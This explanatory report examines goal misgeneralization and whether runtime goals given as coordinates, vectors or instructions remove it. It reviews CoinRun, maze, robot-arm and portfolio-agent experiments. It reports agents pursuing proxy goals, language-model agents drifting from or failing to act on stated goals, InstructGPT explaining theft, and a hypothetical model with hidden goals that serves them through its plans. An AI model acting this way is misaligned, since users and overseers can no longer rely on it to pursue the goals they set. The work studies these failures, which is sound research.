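# Misread goals: does supplying an AI's goal at runtime remove goal misgeneralization or move it?

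## Goals fixed by training and goals supplied at runtime

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. It matters to AI safety because it can happen even when the people training the system reward exactly the right thing. One proposed way to avoid it is to supply the goal as an input at runtime, such as a position to reach, a vector of numbers, or a sentence of English, instead of building a single goal into the system. It is an open question whether this removes the problem or only moves it to another part of the system.

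### A coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The character starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. The networks trained on 100,000 different generated levels, which kept them from memorizing a route, but the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall.

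Then the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent (the field's word for any program that acts in an environment) still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Nobody had ever rewarded it for getting there. On the training levels, however, "get the coin" and "get to the end" required the same moves and earned the same points, so the reward, though correct, did not favor one goal over the other.

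Even "get to the end" is a loose description of what the agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the basic experiment and also tested the agent with an invisible coin. It scored almost the same, so it probably collected coins only by bumping into them on the way.

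These failures differ from plain incompetence, and the difference is visible in the score. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order and had trained alongside a partner bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it expertly and collected repeated penalties. A confused agent would usually have ended near zero, but this one scored far lower because it was skilled at following its partner.

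Langosco and colleagues turned this distinction into a formal test. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it optimizes some reward and one in which it follows fixed reactions. If the agent earned little of the intended reward but the goal-seeking explanation still fits better, that is goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, against about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring the behavior out. An agent that could not reach a mid-level coin even after such tuning would have a capability problem.

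The worry is older than these two papers. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related concerns back to at least 2016, and they credit two works from 2019, one by Hubinger and colleagues and one by Mikulik, as perhaps the first to separate this failure explicitly from a failure of capability. Their own paper added a formal definition and the first experimental demonstrations, and they took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. An earlier public version of the CoinRun work, from 2021, used the name "objective robustness failure". Later researchers have mostly studied when the failure occurs and what prevents it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem, and Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find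 them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that avoided the error by continuing to learn on the altered levels, without any reward information there. Adding variety requires knowing what to vary, which the CoinRun experimenters knew because they had planted the correlation themselves.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training may not teach the true goal if too few training levels separate it from a proxy, a substitute goal that usually calls for the same behavior. Suppose a fraction α of training levels separates the two goals, and scale the total reward per level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops at a policy within some margin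 ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, the proxy-pursuing policy is within that margin, and the training objective doesn't rule it out. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not that it will happen, because which of the acceptable policies the network ends up with depends on its own biases. As a remedy, they propose having an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In theory this prevents the failure, but in their experiments it reduced goal misgeneralization without always eliminating it.

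Goals set by training can also persist through later training on a different goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given color and shape, then trained most of them again on a different object. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Features of the first goal continued to attract agents after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked those features. These are toy mazes, but the results are a reason not to assume that the latest round of training overwrites earlier training.

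### Policies that take the goal as an input

Most of the agents described so far follow a policy, π(a | s), which assigns a probability to each action a given the current state s, such as the pixels on a screen. The policy doesn't take a goal as an input. Any goal the agent pursues is implicit in the trained weights, so changing it requires retraining.

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes a goal g as a further input, so the same weights can produce different behavior in the same situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention policies conditioned on natural-language goals as one existing proposal for reducing goal misgeneralization. The goal comes in three main forms.

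The oldest of these runtime goals is a target state. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide or lift an object to a point in space. The goal was given as the point's three coordinates, and the arm succeeded if the object ended up within a fixed distance of that point.

A goal can also be a vector with no obvious meaning to a human reader. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) controls a humanoid robot this way. A learned function B turns any state of the body into a vector. To ask for a target pose s_g, the operator computes z = B(s_g). To ask for something less definite, the operator writes a reward function r(s) and averages B(s)·r(s) over many sampled states to get z. Sequences of motion are also converted using B. In all three cases, the policy receives only z. *P-BFM* (2026) extends the scheme to uneven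 ground. The vector still specifies the intended behavior, and a policy with access to terrain information adapts the behavior to the ground.

The third form is an instruction. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. People direct agents built on language models in much the same way. Instructions suit goals that no single target state captures. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of folding the laundry. Many final states would satisfy that goal, and any one of them might also satisfy several other goals.

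Training such a policy means drawing a goal for each attempt, letting the policy act, and scoring the result against that goal. The objective is the expected reward averaged over the training goals, so good performance in training does not guarantee good performance off-distribution, meaning with a goal, a situation or a pairing of the two that differs from those seen in training.

In practice, early attempts nearly always fail, and an unbroken run of failures gives the agent nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues got around this by relabelling. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right but would have scored had the net stood further over. The algorithm stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the state it reached as the goal, and counts the second copy as a success. This is valid because the goal affects what the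 agent does but not how the world responds. In a test problem where the agent had to flip a row of bits into a target pattern, a standard learning algorithm could handle at most 13 bits, or 8,192 possible states. With relabelling, it handled 50 bits, or about a quadrillion states. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes and criticizes a simpler variant that drops the reward and imitates the relabelled attempts. This variant learns what each attempt achieved but doesn't learn from its failure to reach the original goal.

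When goals are coordinates, relabelling an attempt only requires recording where the puck stopped. When goals are instructions, something has to judge what the robot did and put it into words. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to do this from video. In one example, the robot is told to put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape in the bowl instead, and the attempt goes back into training as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". On a physical robot arm, the method raised success at a task from zero to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the same training without relabelling. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents. A search that fails to find a supplier under a price cap may still be a sound comparison of suppliers, so it is relabelled as a demonstration of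 that task. Human raters judged about 97% of the new labels correct on one set of web tasks, so about 3% paired a goal with behavior that did not fit it.

Even a correct label involves a choice, since tape in a bowl could be labelled either "put something in the bowl" or "get the tape off the table". *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) makes the general point about robot data that one reached state can serve as an example of many goals, so the person designing the relabelling has to decide which of those goals to teach with it.

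### From wish to behavior

Between a person's wish and a machine's conduct there are four links:

what the person wants → what they state (g) → what the system encodes (φ(g)) → what its behavior pursues

Shah and colleagues, adapting earlier work, drew an earlier version of this chain, distinguishing what the designers want, the specification they train on, and the resulting behavior. A goal-conditioned policy complicates the second of these, because the designer's scoring rule shapes the weights during training, while the user, who is often not the designer, supplies the goal g later.

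The φ in the chain is the goal encoder, the learned function that turns a supplied goal into an internal vector called the latent goal. The encoder is a separate component, the function B, in the humanoid of Li and colleagues. The 2017 robot arm had no separate encoder. Its network took the goal coordinates together with the state, and any encoding happened inside that network. This report uses "goal interpretation" to mean the whole learned mapping from a supplied goal and a situation to the goal the agent actually pursues. It includes the encoder, if there is one, and everything the policy then does with the latent goal in that situation.

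Suppose the person who gave the instruction about the green container wanted its contents in the bowl, and the robot puts the whole container in the bowl. The robot followed the instruction as worded. This is a misspecified goal, a stated goal that fails to express what the person wanted even when the system reads it correctly. The error occurs when the person puts the wish into words.

Suppose the person did want the container in the bowl, and the robot picks up the tape and places it there neatly. If it does so because it took the instruction to call for the tape, this is a misread goal. The statement was adequate, but goal interpretation went wrong somewhere between g and the behavior. The encoder may have [lost the difference between the objects](), or the latent goal may have been fine but the policy acted on it wrongly in this scene.

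Or the weights may favor putting whatever is nearest the gripper into the bowl, regardless of the instruction. That is a hidden objective, a goal fixed in the trained weights that appears in no input and that the system's users did not set. It enters at the last link without passing through the others. In a single episode it can be indistinguishable from a misread goal, since the tape ends up in the bowl either way. Clumsiness can also put the tape there, and misdirection and incompetence are not always clearly distinct in goal-conditioned agents. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning (2025)*, which deals with agents that propose their own targets, notes that judging whether a target is sensible already draws on knowing what the agent can reach.

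The original CoinRun agent had a hidden objective. The reward expressed the designers' goal during training, but at test time the agent received only pixels, so it had no stated goal to misread. Suppose somebody rebuilt the experiment with a goal-conditioned agent and supplied the coin's position, or the words "get the coin", at the start of every level. The input would then specify the coin rather than the end wall, whereas in the original experiment that choice depended on which of the two the network happened to pick up from the reward. This raises the question of what, if anything, training can still get wrong when the goal g is an input.

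## The view that runtime goals remove goal misgeneralization

One answer is that very little can go wrong if the goal is a sentence and the agent contains a model that understands sentences. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) make the fullest case for this answer in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They wrote the essay for a contest on AI risk, and the journal *AI & Society* later published an expanded version.

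They define a "language agent" as a large language model together with a program that calls it repeatedly and files of English sentences that serve as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes a job, relationships and goals. The program logs what the resident observes, has the model score these memories for importance, then gives it the important ones and prompts it to plan the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the other residents for their votes. Nobody had to reward the model for winning elections, because it was given the goal as text.

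Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent trained by reward can infer its goal only from the rewards, and that a trainer who rewards one feature of the environment also rewards any other feature that regularly occurs with it. An agent given a written goal doesn't need to infer it from rewards. They also hold that such a goal "has a clear interpretation in a variety of different behavioral contexts", including those outside the training distribution, because the model can use common sense to plan for the situation.

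### Keys, chests and yellow lines

Both of their main examples come from Langosco and colleagues, who ran several experiments besides CoinRun. In one, an agent moved through a maze of keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key worked very well. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

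The agent had learned to treat a means as an end, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language agent is unlikely to do. Someone can tell it that the goal is to open chests and that keys are useful for opening them, and a model like GPT-4 can easily infer that spare keys are useless. In a maze full of keys, the language agent would take only as many as it needed.

In the other example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers intended. Color and shape always went together in training, so the rewards didn't distinguish between them, and the network's biases determined which one the agent pursued. With a language agent, they write, "you can just tell" it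 which one to pursue, even if the two have been perfectly correlated in every environment it has encountered.

This is the stronger of the two examples, because more training on the same mazes would not have helped. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result, the fraction of training levels that separate the two goals was zero. Stating the goal in a sentence adds information from outside the mazes. A language model's training text describes many yellow things that are not diagonal and many diagonal things that are not yellow, so the model has had ample opportunity to learn the two ideas separately.

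The instruction still has to specify which feature matters, though. "Go to the yellow diagonal line" describes neither object in the test maze. Someone has to add that color matters more than shape, and they can do that in advance only if they have thought of the conflict. Adding a clause is much easier than building new levels, and a user can do it after training, when the conflict turns up. That is a real advantage, but someone still has to think about the conflict.

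### How far the claim goes

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did not run either test with a language agent, so both examples are predictions. They still conclude that stating objectives in natural language "effectively eliminates worries about reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization". To illustrate the possible effect on risk, they start from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that implies a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe from humans losing control of artificial general intelligence, if anyone builds it. One set of illustrative assumptions about language agents lowers this to 0.05%, and a more modest set lowers it to 1.9%. The gap between these figures shows that the argument constrains them only loosely. They also depend on a separate claim that language agents are easier to interpret.

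Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a partial concession in the journal version. They describe a language agent that runs a mining submersible on the seabed, out of contact with its overseers, and finds that the mining is harming an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life. They accept that the agent might keep digging and that this "could be thought of as a form of goal misgeneralization", and add that a human might do the same. On this report's definitions, however, the agent's goal is misspecified. The agent understands the instruction "extract minerals" correctly and follows it, but the people who wrote it would have wanted an exception. The case therefore counts against the idea that a written goal is enough for safety, but it doesn't show that the agent would misread the goal.

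Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also repeat an example from Shah and colleagues that fits their own view less well. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, explained how to steal without getting caught. Its developers had meant it to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it seemed to have learned to give helpful answers regardless of harm. The model correctly interpreted the user's plain English request. It had wrongly generalized a standing rule, held in its weights, about which requests to fulfil. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest adding written constraints such as "Do not harm humans", which might well have helped. But a constraint works only if the model gives it priority over the request, and the model learns that priority in training.

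Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider the worry that the underlying model has goals of its own. For example, a future GPT-10 might develop such goals and write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves them. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs are driving an agent, so it has no reason to answer misleadingly and doesn't know which answers would steer the agent. Its weights do not change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. For extra protection, a weaker model could check each plan for danger.

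In a comment on the forum version of the essay, a reader objected that developers already adjust models based on their behavior on longer tasks and would go on to train versions specifically for agent work. Reward would then shape the weights again, and goal misgeneralization would return. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained to act as an agent and then left to its own devices is "something quite different from a language agent", and that they needed to show only that some ways of building language agents are safer. This reply protects their argument, but it also narrows the range of agents the argument covers. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) lists fine-tuning for autonomous behavior among the ways researchers now make language models more agentic, and its prompts explicitly tell the model that it is a portfolio manager with tools for trading.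 It was reasonable to describe the model behind Smallville as not knowing that it was running an agent, but that description fits agents like these poorly.

Published replies to this argument have not examined whether a written goal really prevents goal misgeneralization. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, retells the keys example and grants that language agents could plausibly make alignment easier, but objects that easier alignment would also help criminals and rogue states build harmful systems. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, responds that Yum would have to show that the added danger from misuse outweighs the reduction in the danger of losing control.

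### Understanding a goal and acting on it

The argument depends on two premises that are easy to confuse. The first is that the model understands the sentence, so it would answer correctly if asked what "open the chests" requires in a maze full of keys. The second is that this understanding governs the agent's actions. The first can be true without the second, just as a student can explain on an exam why people shouldn't text while driving and then do it on the way home.

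Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite the common sense of models like GPT-4 to support the claim about understanding. For the claim about action, they rely on the agent's architecture, which they say makes the stored sentences function as beliefs and desires. But the program can guarantee only that the model receives the goal sentence whenever it makes a plan. The model's output also depends on its weights and the rest of the prompt. Robot experiments raise a similar doubt, since a policy may encode a target but not use it to guide its movements.

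The premise that the agent will understand its goal is also somewhat overstated. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, notes that natural language routinely leaves goals underspecified, and that language-model agents have filled the gaps with unwarranted assumptions and taken risky actions as a result. The instruction "open the chests" does not specify whether the agent should smash one when the keys run out. The survey suggests, among other remedies, having the agent stop and ask, which a language agent is well equipped to do.

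### Words that settle what training leaves open

In several experiments, language resolved an ambiguity that behavior alone could not. The closest to the yellow line is in *Inoculation Prompting*, where Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish too. Next, they trained it again on the same answers, with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each example. When they tested the model without that sentence, it replied in English, though still often in capitals. Training with a sentence about capitals instead produced a model that replied in Spanish with almost no capitalization.

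So one sentence determined which of two perfectly correlated traits the model learned in training. The sentence's meaning also mattered. In a related experiment on models trained to write insecure code, a similar-looking sentence that did not mention the flaw had no such effect. When a sentence relied on an invented fact, it worked only after the researchers taught the model that fact.

This is good evidence that models use the content of a sentence, but the sentence described a trait the researchers did not want and was used during training, so it was not a runtime goal. Tan and colleagues suggest that it made the trait unsurprising, which reduced the pressure on the weights to change. Training on insecure code tends to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects. The added sentence largely prevented this, but prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still bring the wider misbehavior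 back.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used whole documents instead of a sentence. They trained two copies of a model on different explanations of the same cheese preferences, one based on affordability and the other on pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of the preferences, and each copy generalized to the value in its own documents. It is unclear how long such effects last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training a model on documents from another study tended to disappear after later reasoning training. Aligned and misaligned documents also led to similar scores on more realistic chat and agent tests.

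Words help robots in much the same way. A person who pushes a robot arm away from an obstacle may want it to keep further from obstacles or to give less priority to reaching its target quickly. *QuickLAP* (2025) reports that adding spoken or written comments cut the error in the robot's estimate of what the person wanted by more than half. A version that updated its estimate from language alone did just as well, although its language model was also given a description of the push. *Masked IRL* (2025) treats neither instructions nor demonstrations as reliable alone. It uses an instruction such as "Stay away from my laptop" to pick out which features of a demonstration matter, and uses the demonstration to clarify a vague instruction.

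These results support Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's point about color and shape. In all of them, however, the words change what the system learns, whereas a runtime goal has to guide the system's behavior after the weights are fixed.

### When the agent knows that profit is only a means

Arike and colleagues ran a closer test of the keys example, with profit in place of keys. They put language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. In the prompt, they gave the agent the goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held, but instructed it to pursue profit first, as a temporary step, until a condition such as a fund value of $5 billion was met. The agent had to check for itself when to switch back. They also instructed it to sell its high-emission stocks at that point.

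Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved almost exactly as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would predict. In 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 trading quarters, its purchases after the switch never drifted from the emissions goal, and it was only slightly slow to sell its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters of pursuing profit, although it had been told in plain English that profit was a means to an end. In runs where messages also pressed it to keep making money, the researchers asked it at the end what its goal was, and its answer usually did not match the prompt.

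When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift went away, so the drift was not simply due to the instruction being too far back in the context. When they filled the agent's history with meaningless replies of its own, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behavior, though most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

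Tests of newer models show more clearly that a model can understand its goal without acting on it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with the order of the goals reversed, so that the agent cut emissions first and pursued profit afterwards. The newer models consistently recognized when the goal had changed. Most then followed the new goal closely, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and the researchers describe these two as "aware of the correct goal, but seemingly incapable of pursuing it effectively".

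The gap widened when a newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had made all the earlier decisions. After a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the stated goal within ten quarters. The other models generally identified the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the old low-emission ones, although the prompt told them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had set aside evidence that biased prompts distort a model's reasoning, partly because, they argued, a language agent would not receive biased prompts. But an agent's prompt fills up with its own history and with messages from other people, and in this experiment a history of bad decisions was enough to distort later ones.

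Not all of this should be called goal misgeneralization. A portfolio with new money in one place and old money in another only partly serves any goal, and the split may reflect carelessness. The prompt's wording also caused some of the failures. GPT-5-mini often fell short of the profit goal when the prompt left out the explicit requirement about existing holdings, but followed the goal consistently when the requirement was restored. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and resistance to ordinary pressure improved a great deal between the two studies.

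In another test, Menon and colleagues gave the agent two plain, conflicting instructions. The system prompt, where the operator sets the agent's goal, told it to maximize profit, and the user message that followed told it to minimize emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Both instructions were easy to understand, but the models differed in which one they treated as the goal, and the wording of the instructions could not settle that.

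## The objection that the error moves into the reading of the goal

If the wording did not settle which instruction those models followed, something in their training did. The main objection to runtime goals starts there. A supplied goal has no effect until a learned mapping turns it into behavior, and training can produce the wrong mapping just as it produced the wrong goal in CoinRun. In steps, the objection runs as follows:

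1. A system learns goal interpretation from a finite number of examples. Each example joins a goal and a situation to behavior that a trainer demonstrated or scored.
2. Many different mappings fit those examples equally well.
3. These mappings disagree about some goals, situations or pairings that the examples do not cover.
4. The examples therefore leave open which mapping the system learns, and so which goal it will pursue in the cases they do not cover.

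A system that learns an unintended mapping, and has the skill to act on it, will misread a goal in any case where that mapping differs from the intended one. The rebuilt CoinRun agent, with "get the coin" as its input, shows how this could happen. If the coin were still next to the end wall throughout training, a network that mapped the sentence to running to the end would earn the same reward as one that mapped it to collecting the coin.

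The objection has to be pieced together from several authors, most of whom were making a different point. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as a compact code paired with a function that measures progress towards it. According to the survey, the progress function and the policy "both assign meaning to a goal", which implies that the code has no meaning on its own. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, similarly distinguish a goal's form from its meaning. In their example, a reward of 7 means nothing until something connects it to preferences between ways of behaving.

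Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers any learned function, whatever the training method, so it applies to robots that learn by imitation as well as to game-playing agents that learn from reward. An online essay, *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, warns that people take a model's words in their usual sense and get excited about conclusions that the words alone do not support. The essay is about the words a model produces, but the same caution applies to the words of a goal it receives.

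*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating the second and third steps formally. It compares two idealized policies for VLAs that learn from demonstrations. One works out which object the instruction refers to, finds it in the current scene and acts on it. The other is a lookup policy, π(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) is the training instruction most similar to the instruction ℓ. It repeats the movement that went with k(ℓ) and doesn't use the scene to choose what to do. Imitation training favors whichever policy best predicts the demonstrated movements. If each training instruction always came with nearly the same movement, the instruction alone predicts that movement about as well as the instruction and the scene together, so both policies fit the demonstrations about equally well.

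### Ten scenes and sixty pairs

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested robot policies in ten simulated scenes, each holding six objects. An instruction names one object to fetch, so there are 60 possible pairs of scene and instruction. Suppose each scene came with only one instruction throughout training, such as "fetch the soup" in one scene and "fetch the milk" in another. Training would then cover only 10 of the 60 pairs. Jiang and colleagues note that many robot datasets are structured much like this.

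Goal interpretation then amounts to a table with 60 entries, each giving the object the robot fetches for one pair. Training determines ten of these entries. Each of the other 50 could be any of the six objects in its scene, so 6^50 tables, or about 8 × 10^38, fit the training data perfectly.

Almost all of these tables are gibberish, but a few follow simple rules. Under the named-object rule, the robot fetches whatever the instruction names. Under the usual-object rule, it fetches the object it always fetched in that scene, regardless of the instruction. Under the old-spot rule, it goes to the place where the named object stood in training and picks up whatever is there now. All three rules give the right answer on all ten training pairs. But if someone asks for the milk in the soup scene, the named-object rule produces the milk, the usual-object rule produces the soup, and the old-spot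 rule produces whatever is now where the milk stood in training.

Real networks do learn different rules from similar data. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports two tests that separate them. The researchers first swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction the same. Five VLAs closed their grippers almost exclusively at the requested object's training position. This showed that they weren't tracking the object itself, but they could have been following either the instruction or the scene, because that position was also the scene's usual destination. The researchers then kept the original scene and asked for a different object. Three of the policies still went to the scene's usual destination, while those in Physical Intelligence's π family went to the newly named object's training position. The four policies that Jiang and colleagues tested also went mostly for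 the scene's usual object.

A policy without a goal input has only one table entry per scene, and training settles all ten. Adding a goal input creates 50 open entries, so it is worse if we only count open entries. But the shorter table has none only because the policy can do just one thing in each scene. It fetches the soup in the soup scene even when someone wants the milk, so it would get all 50 unseen requests wrong. A goal-conditioned policy that follows the usual-object rule behaves the same way, so it is no worse. The shorter table also covers only the ten training scenes. In a new scene, or a training scene where someone has moved the objects, a policy without a goal input faces the same ambiguity as the CoinRun agent.

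### What the count leaves out

The figure 6^50 greatly overstates the uncertainty, because every learning method favors some of these tables over others. Brown and Young, who studied maze agents with no goal input, could predict many of the agents' preferences from their training histories. Their model describes each agent with ten numbers, roughly one for each color and shape, and simulates how training would change them. It uses 57 settings shared across all 298 agents in the larger version of the study. After the researchers fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals in turn.

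A predictable preference helps only if it favors the intended mapping. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than color did, whereas the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line mostly followed color and went for the yellow gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the yellow-gem result and traced it to which of the image's red, green and blue channels the agent had learned to use to detect its goal, an arbitrary detail that the experiment's designers had not meant to matter.

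Pretraining on language gives a network a much better-informed preference. In ordinary text, "fetch the milk" refers to milk, and almost never to whatever usually stands on the table. A network that starts from a language model should therefore favor the named-object rule before it receives any robot demonstrations. This is the best reason to expect Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's language agents to read their goals correctly.

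However, later training on a narrower task can erode this preference. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning VLAs on robot tasks shifted their internal vectors from clustering by object to clustering by scene. Text-only models can have a similar problem. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found that models fine-tuned on one classification question sometimes kept answering it after the prompt changed, although general instruction training afterwards largely fixed this.

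Trainers can also rule out rival mappings directly by varying the pairings. One demonstration of fetching the milk in the soup scene contradicts the usual-object rule. It barely reduces the number of tables that fit, which is still 6^49, but that number matters less than which simple rules survive. A single demonstration may not be enough in practice, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues' argument about rare separating levels also applies to rare separating pairs.

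The variation also has to be of the right kind. Asking for all six objects in every scene would eliminate the usual-object rule but not the old-spot rule, because each object would still be in its old spot. To eliminate the old-spot rule, trainers have to move the objects while keeping the instruction the same.

Chen and colleagues first checked whether more demonstrations of the original kind would help. As they increased the training data from 25% to 100% of the original set, success with swapped objects or changed targets stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the ordinary tasks. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement because the scene had changed, and trained the policy on each demonstration together with its counterpart. In tests on a physical robot arm, with training limited to 400 demonstrations, success with objects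 in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

In an early version of the method, Chen and colleagues mirrored simulated scenes from front to back, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scenes called for different movements but looked much the same in the camera images, so the new pairs made the lookup rule useless without giving the policy any way to distinguish the right movement.

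Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions instead in *RoboFollow*, and they offer a measure of how much a scene reveals about the task. Their "scene entropy", H(T | S), is the uncertainty, in bits, about the task T when only the scene S is known. In the example with ten scenes and one instruction each, it is zero. If training used all six instructions equally often in every scene, it would be log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. It is 0.88 bits for LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, and 3.78 bits for RoboFollow, where most scenes support 16 tasks.

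This much variety forced the policies to use the instruction, but not to use it correctly everywhere. After training on the RoboFollow data, the policy π0.5 averaged about 92% at choosing the right target in familiar conditions, with partial credit for getting some stages of a task right. The average fell to 56% when the researchers swapped the objects' positions, and to 38.5% when they kept the scene the same but recombined familiar words into new instructions. The drop after the swap is what one would expect if the policy had partly learned to go to the target's old spot, which varying the instructions alone can't rule out.

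Work on other systems supports the same conclusion. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests instruction following in self-driving cars, recommends training on matched starting scenes that allow several maneuvers, such as passing a car or following it, so that the correct one depends on the instruction. In *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), researchers gave robot policies extra training in connecting instructions to what they refer to. On two tests of instruction following, the best policy scored 79.1% and 76.1% when objects started in positions that the extra training had not included, and 67.7% and 45.8% in scenes left out of that training entirely. The policies therefore applied what they had learned about reading instructions to new cases, but less well as the cases became less familiar.

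### When the surroundings act as a goal

In all these experiments, someone could at least state the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) studies a simple environment in which an experimenter could set some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was "often inexplicable". The researchers tentatively propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, which they call implicit goal conditioning.

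This paper was written for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop limited accepted reports to four pages (NeurIPS, *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2023), so the paper is better treated as a source of hypotheses than as a measurement. Its hypothesis is still a good one, because the formula π(a | s, g) allows a policy to take its goal from the state s as well as from g. For a policy that follows the usual-object rule, the soup scene itself works as an instruction to fetch the soup.

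Only part of the mixture that Dorn and colleagues describe would count as misreading. If the input had no setting for a goal, the fault lies in what the user was able to express, because nobody stated that goal adequately.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a related effect in an agent that did have a stated goal. The researchers put the agent in a small grid world where a locked door blocked the way, and it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the key still influenced the agent's behavior systematically. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had predicted that a language agent would have no interest in useless keys, so the result counts somewhat against their prediction. However, the effect is much weaker than an agent giving up its goal to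 get a key.

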